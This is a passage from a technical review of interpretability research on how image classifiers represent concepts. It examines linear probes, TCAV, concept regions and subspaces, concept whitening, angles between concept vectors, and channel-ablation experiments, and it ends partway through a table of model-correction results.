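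They compared this region classifier with a linear probe, using 200 examples with each concept and 200 without. The data were MNIST digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. The region classifier was substantially more accurate on all three, and the gap was widest in the deepest layers. The accuracies plotted by layer in the paper range from roughly 75% to 100% for digits, 70% to 100% for heartbeats and 50% to 100% for birds, so the gap on digits cannot be much more than 25 percentage points.

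For a ResNet-50 trained on the birds, *Concept Activation Regions* gives an average accuracy at the last hidden layer of 89% for region classifiers and 87% for linear probes, each with a margin of one point. The gap was larger in Inception-v3, the main network for the birds, where the region classifier reached 93%. The fitting method may also explain some of the difference, because Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the linear probe by stochastic gradient descent and the region classifier with a standard support vector solver.

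The digits show most clearly that a linear probe may fail because a layer has too few units. The concept "loop" consists of the digits 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, and the label depends only on the digit, so a 2 written without a loop still counts. The last two hidden layers of this network have only 10 and 5 units. If each digit forms one tight cluster in such a layer, and the ten clusters are in general position, Cover's theorem gives the number of ways a flat boundary can divide them into two groups. With 10 units, all 1,024 divisions are possible, but with 5 units only 764 are. A failure for this reason tells us little about convolutional layers with hundreds of channels.

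Regions refute the linear claim for a label such as "stripes" in the four-animal example, because no direction detects it. But "tiger stripes" and "zebra stripes" each have a direction, so the label covers two sub-concepts that the layer stores separately. Fitting a linear probe to each narrower label would distinguish this case from a concept that has no linear form at all. The narrower labels have to be chosen before seeing the activations. Otherwise, a researcher could keep splitting a concept until every piece is a small cluster with its own direction, and no result could count against the linear claim.

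Crabbé and van der Schaar also replace the TCAV score with the share of a class's images that fall inside the concept's region. Across all pairs of bird species and concepts, this share correlated at 0.86 with the true share of images showing the concept, against 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV wrongly linked yellow wings to American crows. The design of the comparison favours regions, since a perfect probe would match the true share even if the network did not use the concept. TCAV is meant to measure a concept's effect on the class score, which can differ from how often the concept appears.

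### Concepts as subspaces

Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, represent each concept as a linear subspace, meaning all weighted sums of several directions. Their method needs no concept labels. It collects activation vectors from many image positions, writes each as a combination of as few of the others as possible, and clusters vectors that help to reconstruct one another. It then uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variation, to find directions that span each cluster.

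Every activation vector splits into one part per concept, plus a remainder outside all the subspaces. In the last hidden layer, the class score is a dot product with a weight vector w, apart from a constant, so it splits in the same way:

φ · w = φ¹ · w + φ² · w + … + φ^⊥ · w

Here φ¹ is the part in the first subspace and φ^⊥ is the remainder. The completeness of a set of concepts is 1 − |w^⊥|²/|w|², where w^⊥ is the part of w that lies outside all the subspaces.

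Vielhaben and colleagues applied this to ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50. To reach a completeness of 0.5, they needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class, with 44.2 dimensions each, compared with 146.7 single PCA directions. They conclude that subspaces explain a class much more concisely. The subspaces do leave fewer concepts to name, but they use more dimensions in total, about 212 (4.8 × 44.2) compared with about 147.

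An earlier paper, *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022), found that single PCA directions did not pick out the ball as a concept in the ImageNet class "basketball", whereas a subspace could. But PCA uses no labels. It chooses perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the activations vary along them, so a linear probe trained on labelled balls might have found a direction that PCA missed.

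A concept may need fewer than 44 dimensions even if its cluster spans 44. In the earlier two-channel example, stripes add a single direction, but striped images lie at (1, 0), or at (1.6, 0.8) if they are also red. These two points span both dimensions because the images differ in redness. A cluster of car windows could likewise spread over many dimensions because windows differ in shape, tint and lighting.

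The class score also depends on only one direction within each subspace, the projection of w onto it. Moving in the other 43 or so dimensions doesn't change that class's score, though it may affect other classes. This result is therefore compatible with the linear claim. It suggests that a cluster contains several kinds of variation, but without labels it cannot show whether these are sub-concepts or other concepts that happen to occur in the same places.

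### When the size of an activation matters

A third objection is that a longer vector along a concept's direction does not necessarily mean more of that concept. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) make this point about ReLU networks in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. Each ReLU is either on or off, and each pattern of on and off units defines a flat-sided region of activation space, called a polytope. Within one polytope, the rest of the network multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector. Lengthening an activation vector can move it across a boundary, which changes both the matrix and the added vector.

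The predicted class can change with distance along a single direction. Let x be that distance, and let the next layer compute the scores for two classes, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(2x − 3). At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 0, so the network predicts class A, but at x = 4 they are 4 and 5, so it predicts class B.

Black and colleagues saw this in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they multiplied the hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar by a large enough factor, the network classified the photograph as a cheetah. They then tested three predictions.

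Researchers expected small regions of the activation space to have a single meaning each, even where a direction passes through several of them. When they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and from the language model GPT-2, most clusters did have one meaning.

Second, they expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They counted the units that switch on or off between two activation vectors and divided that count by the distance between the vectors. This density of boundaries was higher for images of different classes. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and it did not appear in an untrained network.

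Third, they expected a direction to change its meaning where it crosses many boundaries. This was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but scaling activations up often changed the class where boundaries were sparse. Likewise, in the small example, unit B switches on at x = 1.5, but the class changes at x = 3, well inside a polytope.

These results do not refute the linear claim, which concerns whether a concept can be read from a layer, not how later layers respond to it. The scaling test also enlarges every concept in the image at once, often beyond the range that real photographs produce. Black and colleagues found directions in both networks that each had largely one meaning, and they do not rule out linear features. Their argument does limit the use of a CAV, because the TCAV derivative describes a very small step from a real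 activation, and a large step in the same direction can have a different effect.

### The choice of labelled images

Even when a linear probe works, its direction depends on the photographs used to fit it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured this on a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. They fitted linear probes for 32 concepts twice, once on ADE20k and once on Pascal, two of the datasets in Broden.

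Both sets of probes worked fairly well, with an average AUC of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it. But the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, and for "rock" the cosine was slightly negative. Two random directions in this layer's 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine about 0.04 above or below zero.

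Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedrooms are often close views of a person or animal on a bed, while ADE20k shows the whole room. Probes fitted to the two collections can therefore use different cues that appear alongside the same concept.

However, probes with low cosines may still detect the same thing, because many weight vectors can separate the same two groups of images in a large space, especially when channels carry overlapping information. Testing each probe on the other collection would help show whether they do. If the "rock" probe fitted on ADE20k also detects rocks in Pascal, the two vectors are different readouts of one concept. If it fails, at least one of them depends on cues peculiar to its own collection. In both cases, calling either vector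 "the direction for rock" would be an overstatement.

The choice of images also affects which labels single channels receive. Ramaswamy and colleagues applied Network Dissection to 123 channels, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, and found that about half received very different labels (60 channels according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). One channel was labeled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. Channels that detect both concepts explain few of these cases, because only 7 of the 69 passed the detection threshold for both labels.

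### Concepts harder to learn than the classes they explain

If a network recognises bathrooms by their bathtubs, bathtubs should be at least as easy to detect as bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear probes to detect concepts from the Broden dataset in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the probes by average precision, which is high when the images a probe ranks highest contain the concept, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is.

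The median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use them to explain. On a collection of bird photographs, the figures were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that an existing method gave as the main explanation for it: toilet (39.9%), shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door (9.6%).

These scores are lower than the accuracies above partly because they use a different measure. Suppose a probe detects 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On a balanced test, it is 87.5% accurate. If only one image in 365 contains the concept, the rate Ramaswamy and colleagues used for Broden, just 4% of the images it flags are correct. Net2Vec's classification test and the tests of concept regions used balanced sets, so their accuracies are a poor guide to how well a probe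 would find a rare concept in ordinary photographs.

The comparison also puts concepts at a disadvantage. The scene network learned its classes from a large training set made for that purpose, while each concept had only a linear probe on frozen activations, sometimes trained with little more than ten positive examples. Using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference, which rules out the mismatch between ImageNet and scenes as an explanation. Another possible explanation is that the probes used activations averaged over the whole image, which dilutes the signal from a small object such as a tap.

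A concept can also contribute to a class without being easy to detect. Weak evidence for a bathtub, a toilet and tiles can add up to strong evidence for a bathroom. But a vector that detects bathtubs poorly is doubtful evidence that the network relies on bathtubs, because much of its response may come from other things in the room.

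## Angles between concept vectors

A probe can detect its own concept accurately and still respond to another one. One way to check for this is to measure the angle between the two concepts' vectors, though the result depends on which vectors one compares. Chen and colleagues compared the activation vectors of individual images, while Nicolson and colleagues compared concept activation vectors (CAVs) fitted to sets of images. The strict form of the claim that concepts have separate directions requires a cosine near 0.

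### How concept whitening works

Chen and colleagues expected activation vectors in a standard network to point in similar directions whatever the images show, for two reasons. First, the vectors may all lie far from the origin on the same side, so that any two form a small angle. Second, even if the vectors are centred on the origin, they may be spread mostly along one direction, so that the vectors for two unrelated groups of images near the same end have a high cosine similarity.

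Their remedy, concept whitening, replaces one batch normalisation layer. Batch normalisation standardises each channel separately and leaves the channels correlated with one another. Whitening removes the correlations too. If μ is the average activation vector and Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels, whitening turns an activation vector z into

ψ(z) = W(z − μ), where WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The activations then have variance 1 along every direction, and no two perpendicular directions are correlated. A rotation preserves both properties, so the method can turn the axes towards chosen concepts without undoing the whitening. Given a set of example images for each of k concepts, it looks for perpendicular axes q₁, …, qₖ that maximise

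Σⱼ [average of qⱼ · ψ(z) over the images of concept j]

Training alternates between the two goals. Batches of training photographs update the network's weights, the average μ and the matrix W, while the rotation stays fixed. After every 20 batches, a step on the concept images updates only the rotation.

Whitening a layer of a trained network takes only one more pass over the training data. On Places365, whitening one layer changed average accuracy from 53.6% to 53.3% in VGG16, from 54.5% to 53.9% in ResNet18, from 54.7% to 54.9% in ResNet50 and from 55.3% to 55.5% in DenseNet161. The extra pass may explain the small gains. In ResNet18, whitening the 16th layer reduced accuracy the most, to 53.5%. Chen and colleagues measured the angles at that layer.

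### Similarity within and between concepts

The concept images came from MS COCO, a collection of photographs with boxes drawn around 80 kinds of object, such as airplanes, beds and people. Chen and colleagues cropped the photographs to the boxes and trained the whitened ResNet18 on seven of the 80 concepts. They defined the similarity of concepts p and q as the average cosine over all pairs of images, one from each concept:

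d(p, q) = average of (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), with x from p and y from q

Setting q = p gives the similarity within a concept. They then divided the similarity between two concepts by the similarity within them:

ratio(p, q) = d(p, q) / √(d(p, p) d(q, q))

A ratio near 1 means that images of different concepts are about as similar as images of the same concept. The comparison included a third network without whitening, in which an auxiliary loss trained the first few channels of the layer to classify the concepts. The last column of the table, which is not in the paper, divides the first figure by the second to give a rough value for the average similarity within a concept.

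| Layer 16 of ResNet18 | Between concepts | Ratio | Within a concept (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Standard, with concept loss | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Whitened | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.14 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the problems they predicted do occur in standard networks, and that whitening is crucial for representing pure concepts.

### What a cosine of 0.74 can show

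A shared offset can produce a high cosine between activation vectors even when the concepts' own contributions are orthogonal. Suppose one concept adds (1, 0) to the activations and another adds (0, 1), but every image's activations also include a constant (3, 3). The activation vectors are then (4, 3) and (3, 4), and their cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The readout (1, −1) still gives 1 for the first concept and −1 for the second, the same as without the constant.

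If the seven concepts have equally many images, the averages in the table give an average cosine over all pairs in the standard network of (0.79 + 6 × 0.74) / 7, or about 0.75. When every vector has length 1, this is also the squared length of their mean. So about 75% of a typical vector's squared length comes from a component common to all seven concepts, which cannot help to tell them apart.

The other 25% is variation around the mean. The same averages give an estimate of the share of this variation that lies between concepts: (within − overall) / (1 − overall), where "overall" is the average over all pairs. This share is about 16% for the standard network and 46% for the network with the concept loss. The loss therefore nearly tripled it, while the average cosine between concepts stayed at 0.74. These figures are rough because the averages are rounded, but rounding can't explain a difference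 this large.

The estimate for the whitened layer is only 8% because whitening gives all 512 directions the same variance, including the many unrelated to these seven concepts. This is not a defect, but it means the low cosine isn't evidence that the groups are tighter or better separated.

Batch normalisation centres each channel, but the concept images could still share an offset for either of two reasons. Batch normalisation normally adds a learned constant to each channel after centring. It also computes the centre from whole scenes, and close crops of a horse and a book may both differ from a typical scene in the same way, for example by having one large object and little background.

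The rotation towards the concepts also contributes little to the drop in cosine from 0.74 to 0.05, because a rotation does not change angles. The drop should come from centring and decorrelation, which don't use the concept labels. Concepts not used in training would therefore probably have low cosines in the whitened layer too.

Angles also depend on the scale of the channels. Godfrey and colleagues showed that one can multiply a channel in a ReLU network by a positive number and rescale the next layer's weights to keep the output the same for every image. If one concept adds (1, 1) to a pair of channels and another adds (1, −1), their vectors are perpendicular. Tripling the first channel changes the vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine becomes 0.8. The strict form of the claim that directions are separate can therefore be true of one network and false of another that computes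 the same function. Rescaling doesn't affect the looser form, because a readout can compensate by shrinking its weight on the first channel.

Chen and colleagues are right that, in a standard network, the activation vectors of different concepts are far from perpendicular when measured from the origin. Using each concept's average activation vector as its direction would give nearly the same direction for every concept. They are also right that a layer can discriminate well between concepts without making them perpendicular, as their network with the concept loss shows. But this weakens their case against standard networks, because it means a high cosine is compatible with good separation.

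The measurements also don't show that the concept activation vectors (CAVs) of different concepts nearly coincide. A CAV separates images with the concept from images without it, so an offset common to both sets cancels out. But if the images with the concept are crops and the others are whole scenes, that difference doesn't cancel, and every CAV may point partly from "scene" to "crop", whatever the crops show.

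Cones around the origin have a similar problem in vision transformers, a different type of image model. For each of 1,000 visual concepts, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, fitted a cone to the vectors of 50 images and set a minimum and maximum vector length. These regions contained about 94% of new images of their concept. But in a test set where half the images showed the concept, only 50% to 55% of the images inside a region did. The width of each cone depends on its most distant example, so a few unusual images can make it too wide to be selective. A direction with a threshold could still detect the concept.

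### Are the whitened axes pure?

Chen and colleagues also tested how well each axis detects its concept. For 14 concepts, they measured how often a crop of the concept scored higher on its axis than a crop of one of the other 79 concepts. Whitened axes generally did better than CAVs and the best single channel of a standard network. At layer 16, the whitened axes scored 0.99 for "airplane", 0.97 for "person" and 0.91 for "bed".

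The comparison puts CAVs at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues trained each CAV to distinguish crops of its concept from random Places365 scenes, but tested it on distinguishing those crops from other crops. A classifier can do well at the first task by recognising close-ups, which doesn't help with the second. By contrast, they trained the whitened axes on seven concepts together, using only crops, and required the axes to be perpendicular. CAVs trained against crops of other objects would have been a fairer baseline.

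Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023) independently tested the purity of whitened axes in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*. A small non-linear classifier predicts every concept's label from the value on one concept's axis, and another classifier does the same from that concept's true label. Their score penalises differences between the two sets of predictions, and runs from 0 for a pure representation to 1. It does not penalise an axis for carrying information that the true label also carries, as the label "banana" does about "yellow".

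On two datasets of synthetic shapes, concept whitening was at least as impure as methods trained without concept labels. Networks trained to output each concept directly were the purest. The methods ranked in the same order whether the concepts varied independently or were strongly correlated.

Whitening can leave axes impure for two reasons. First, uncorrelated values may still depend on each other. For example, if one channel takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and a second channel is its square, their correlation is zero, but the first determines the second. Second, if two concepts are correlated in the images, perfect detectors for them would be correlated too, so whitening prevents both axes from being perfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this second problem, giving airplanes and sky as an example, and suggest allowing correlation within groups of related concepts.

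### Red triangles

Nicolson and colleagues varied the relationship between two concepts deliberately. They built Elements, a synthetic dataset whose images each contain four objects. In its simple version, an object is red, green or blue, has one of four shapes, and is striped, spotted or solid. They trained a convolutional network with six layers on each of three variants:

- *Independent*: every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely.
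- *Partly tied*: only triangles can be red, but triangles can also be green or blue.
- *Always together*: every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red.

Several concept activation vectors (CAVs) were fitted for each concept, each against a different random set of images, and the cosines between CAVs were averaged. The average cosine between "red" and "triangle" was not positive when the two concepts occurred independently in the images, and was slightly positive when they were partly correlated. When they always occurred together, it was close to the cosine between two CAVs for the same concept.

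Nicolson and colleagues got a consistent result from a second measurement, in which they projected images of one concept onto the CAV of the other. In the independent variant, triangles scored about the same as random images on the "red" CAV, but in the other two variants they scored higher than random images. This measures entanglement more directly than an angle does, because entanglement means that one concept's CAV responds to images of another concept.

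The two CAVs may be similar because of the images used to fit them, rather than because the tie in the training data pushed the two directions together inside the network. Those images apparently followed the same rules as the training images. In the third variant, the "red" set and the "triangle" set therefore both consist entirely of red triangles. Classifiers trained on them would learn nearly the same vector in any network, even one that kept colour and shape perfectly separate. In the second variant, the "red" images also contain only triangles. The experiment shows that CAVs become entangled when concepts occur together, but it doesn't measure how much of the entanglement is in the network.

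The colours showed the opposite pattern. An object can't be both red and green, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network encodes "red" partly as "not green and not blue". But the fitting procedure alone could produce the negative cosines. Suppose red, green and blue add perpendicular vectors of equal length to a layer's activations. Each image has four objects, so the amounts of the three colours always add up to four, and adding the same number to all three of a detector's weights only shifts its output by a constant. The shortest weight vector that detects red is then proportional to (2, −1, −1), and the one for green to (−1, 2, −1). Their cosine is −3/6, or −0.5, even though the encoding directions are perpendicular.

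With six colours, the same reasoning gives a cosine of −0.2. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in the standard version of Elements, which has six colours, and suspect that the number of colours is the reason. They expect such neat groups to be rare in photographs of real scenes.

### From an angle to a wrong explanation

In the partly tied variant, "red" received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", as described in the first section. In the independent variant, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores for that class across several layers, so a small overlap was apparently enough to change the result.

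TCAV is vulnerable to small overlaps between concept vectors because it counts only the sign of each derivative. Let r and t be perpendicular unit vectors for red and triangle, and let the fitted vector for red be 0.96r + 0.28t. If the class score changes along t but not along r, its derivative along the fitted vector is 0.28 times its derivative along t. The two derivatives have the same sign for every image, so "red" receives the same TCAV score as "triangle".

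The network's perfect accuracy on this class doesn't rule out that it also uses red, because red objects in this variant are always triangles. A better test would be to add a striped red square, which the variant excludes, to an image. If this raised the score for "striped triangles" more than adding a striped blue square did, the network would be using red.

*ICON decomposition* (2026) points out that any score computed for one concept at a time can flag a concept the model never used. Testing one vector for significance against random vectors does not prevent this, because an entangled vector can have a large and repeatable effect.

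### Layers and image position

An angle or a TCAV score also describes only one layer. Nicolson and colleagues asked when adding a vector u in an early layer has the same effect as adding a vector v in a later one. If f computes the later layer from the earlier, this requires

f(a + u) = f(a) + v for every activation vector a

They proved that, for a smooth f, this holds only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats at every step along u. A ReLU breaks this condition. Adding 2 to a channel before the ReLU raises its output by 2 if the channel was at 3, by 1 if it was at −1, and not at all if it was at −5.

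The scores can conflict between layers. For the Elements class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer tested. Scores from at least a quarter of the layers conflicted with those from the other layers for 23% of the combinations of class and concept in Elements, and for 14% in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

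A concept's position in the images also affects its vector. Nicolson and colleagues gave a CAV a separate weight for each channel at each position, so stripes on the left and stripes on the right can produce different vectors. They trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For that class, the CAV for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the CAV for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. Averaging the activations over all positions before fitting would remove this difference, but would also hide that the network responds differently to the two sides.

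### Three sources of a high cosine

Two CAVs can be similar because the concepts occurred together in the network's training data, because they occur together in the images used to fit the vectors, or because they share something that people would also recognise.

The effect of training data is clearest on test images where the concepts vary independently. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher trained networks to recognise six kinds of 3D shape. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) always appeared together or not at all. On test images where the shapes appeared independently, accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. The networks had apparently learned the torus and used it as a stand-in for the icosphere. These networks trained directly on concept labels, and the study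 measured accuracy instead of angles, so it doesn't show how often ordinary classifiers merge two concepts.

Weaker correlations lowered accuracy much less. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere fell only once its correlation with the torus reached about 0.9. With less data, it fell at lower correlations, probably because too few training images then contained only one of the two shapes.

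The choice of images used to fit concept vectors can make them similar, even when the network stays the same. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs to medical concepts in a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma. When the negative examples were images without any vascular structures, the vector for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to that of any other concept, with a cosine of 0.11. This pattern disappeared when they used random images as negatives.

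A shared negative set could have this effect even if the concepts had nothing in common. If the average activations for two concepts (a and b) and for the negatives (c) are all perpendicular to one another and have length 1, the differences a − c and b − c have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −c. Overlap between the positive examples can have the same effect. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk", and many of the photographs of hedges also showed a path or road.

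The third source, overlap in meaning, would remain even if both sets of images were perfectly balanced. Cubes and cylinders, for example, both have flat faces and sharp edges, and Heidemann and colleagues found signs that their networks used common features for the two shapes. When the cube was correlated with the torus, accuracy for the cylinder fell to 77%, although the cylinder varied independently of both. Training a separate network for each shape raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21 percentage points. A high cosine between "cube" and "cylinder" could therefore reflect features that help a network recognise both, and sharing features is a reasonable way to store the two concepts.

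Changing either the training images or the probe images while keeping the other set fixed can separate these explanations. If the cosine falls when the same network is probed with images in which the concepts vary independently, the original probe images were at least partly responsible. If two networks trained on different data give different cosines for the same probe images, the difference comes from the networks. Fitting CAVs in all three Elements networks with images from the independent variant would allow this second comparison, although blue triangles would be unfamiliar to the network trained only on red ones.

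Most studies of photographs cannot make this distinction. Erogullari and colleagues compared the cosines between CAVs for 40 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, with how often the attributes occur together. Attributes that often occurred together tended to have similar CAVs, as "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" did. The CelebA images used to train the networks, the CelebA images used to fit the vectors, and the expression itself could all contribute to this similarity, since smiling raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth. The vectors still detected their concepts almost as well after Erogullari and colleagues made them nearly perpendicular, so the high cosines did not show that the concepts were inseparable.

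## Changing one concept and watching the others

Probes and angles describe a layer's activations, but not how later layers use them. An intervention edits the activations while the photograph stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the edit. If a network uses stripes and red separately, removing stripes from a layer should not change the effect of red.

This prediction can fail even if the layer stores the two concepts separately. A class such as "striped triangles" depends on both properties, so a triangle may stop raising the class's score once the stripes are gone. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train an added concept layer so that the concepts' effects on the output add up, but an ordinary classifier doesn't have to combine concepts this way. The clearest tests use outputs that depend on only one of the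 two concepts.

### Removing a direction

In the two-channel example from the first section, stripes add (1, 0) to the activations and red adds (0.6, 0.8). A common way to remove a concept is to project out a vector v of length 1:

a′ = a − (v · a) v

Setting a channel to zero is the special case in which v is that channel's axis.

Suppose v is the encoding direction of stripes, (1, 0). Projecting it out moves a striped image to (0, 0), as intended, but also moves a red image from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8). A later layer that detects red with the weights (0, 1.25), which ignore stripes, still outputs 1, while one with the weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs 0.64 instead of 1. Projecting out an encoding direction therefore harms another concept only if the network's own readout of that concept also responds to the one removed.

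Now suppose v is the readout for stripes, scaled to length 1 as (0.8, −0.6). The red image stays where it was, but the striped image moves to (0.36, 0.48), which is the vector for red at 60% strength. An exact removal needs both vectors. It measures the amount of stripes with the readout r = (1, −0.75) and subtracts that amount along the encoding direction w = (1, 0):

a′ = a − (r · a) w

This edit moves the striped and red image from (1.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 0.8), where a plain red image lies. Damage to other concepts can therefore come from either the network or the analyst's choice of vector.

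### Do selective channels matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, set one channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the network's loss on test images rose. They used a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They compared the damage with each channel's class selectivity:

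selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's average activation for the class that excites it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 1 for a channel that responds to only one class and 0 for a channel that responds equally to all classes.

More selective channels were not more important to the networks. The rank correlation between a channel's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095 for MNIST and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, and removing selective channels from the ResNet-50 did no more harm than removing others. Most of the negative correlation came from early layers, while later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective channels might even harm a network, and that studying them might mislead researchers.

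However, class selectivity is a poor measure of whether concepts align with single channels. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. A channel that outputs 1 for every animal and 0 for every vehicle perfectly detects the concept "animal", but its class selectivity is only 0.29. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A channel can also matter without being selective at all. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes two neurons that individually carry no information about the class but together determine it.

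### Damage to single classes

The test loss is also an average over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment on AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet or Places, and recorded accuracy for each class. One channel in conv5 of the Places AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for "youth hostel" and by 15 for "bedroom". Removing a channel that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for "waterfall" by 50 points.

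Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier study's finding that removing more selective channels did less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it did more damage to the class it affected most. Both results are possible because a selective channel can be crucial for a few classes and irrelevant to hundreds of others. With 365 equally large classes, a loss of 50 points on one class lowers the average by only 0.14 points.

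For more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. With 365 classes, the worst-affected class will usually lose accuracy even if the changes are random, so this figure needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated back. This generally hurt the worst-affected class less than removing a channel did. Network Dissection had shown that AlexNet's channels match labelled concepts better than random directions do, and this experiment shows that the network's output also depends on channels in a more specialised way than it depends on random directions.

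Training with dropout can weaken this specialisation. Dropout switches off a random half of a layer's channels in each training step, and Zhou and colleagues applied it to conv5 in another AlexNet. Overall accuracy was only 2 points lower, but removing any one channel did much less damage to the class it affected most, and far fewer channels matched a labelled concept.

Removing several channels has a larger effect than removing one. For each class, Zhou and colleagues removed channels one after another, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on that class. Accuracy on the class fell by about 28 points on average after five removals and by more than 40 after ten, while removing random channels made almost no difference.

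Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, examined the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 trained on Places365. They ranked its 512 channels by how much removing each one hurt recognition of "ski resort" in training images, then removed groups of channels and tested the network on new images. The four most important channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four reduced accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0% (guessing gives 50%). Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

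Bau and colleagues also kept only the top 20 channels and removed the other 492. The network still reached 77.7% on ski resorts, but its accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. Across classes, removing the 20 most important channels for a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points.

Most of the 0.7-point drop in overall accuracy came from classes other than ski resorts, since one class out of 365 can account for at most 0.27 points. Other snowy or mountainous scenes presumably use the same channels. This fits the finding that the channels important to many classes matched labelled concepts best.

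These experiments show that the network uses particular channels for particular classes, but not that each channel carries only one concept. Removing a channel that responded to both snow and white bedsheets would also make the network worse at recognizing ski resorts, and possibly bedrooms. To test whether concepts are separate, one has to remove one concept and measure whether the others change.

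### Removing a group and checking the rest

Bau and colleagues came closer to this test with a generator, a convolutional network that produces images instead of classifying them. They removed the 20 channels that best matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. Across 10,000 images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. In the example pictures, the buildings stayed the same, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had blocked them. Bau and colleagues did not measure the effect on buildings, and a result for a generator may not carry over to a classifier.

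In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet on ImageNet without labels, then trained a linear readout for the 1,000 classes. Using a separate set of pictures, they identified the units that responded most to faces, scenes, bodies or written words, and silenced one group at a time. Silencing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy (how often the true class is among the network's five best guesses) by 53.2 points on the ten worst-affected classes. Those classes included several dog breeds and "seat belt", whose photographs often show people. Silencing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points.

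Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from silencing one group of units was almost uncorrelated with the damage from silencing another (average correlation 0.02). Silencing the same number of random units did not produce selective losses. This is good evidence that the network processes broad kinds of content through separable groups of units. But Prince and colleagues chose groups that did not overlap, which excluded any unit that served two kinds of content equally. Broad kinds of content, such as faces and scenes, are also much easier to separate than similar concepts, such as a beard and a moustache.

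### When removing one concept damages others

In practice, researchers remove directions to stop a network from relying on something irrelevant, such as a watermark that happened to appear with one class in training. P-ClArC projects out the unwanted concept's vector as above, but sets each image's projection to the average for clean images instead of to zero. Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reactive Model Correction* that this assumes all other concepts lie perpendicular to the removed one, and they test that assumption.

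One test used generated pictures of two classes of birds. A third of the training images of the first class had a green box added and were labelled as the second class. Another test used photographs of skin lesions in which plasters, pen marks and light reflections accompany particular diagnoses. The table shows accuracy on images without these features, before and after P-ClArC removed the vector for the box, or the three vectors for the features in the skin photographs.

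| Network | Birds, before | Birds, after | Skin lesions, before | Skin lesions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 98.8% | 40.1% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| VGG16 | 98.8% | 59.9% | 79.5% | 63.8% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 99.4% | 91.6% | 85.3% | 51.5% |

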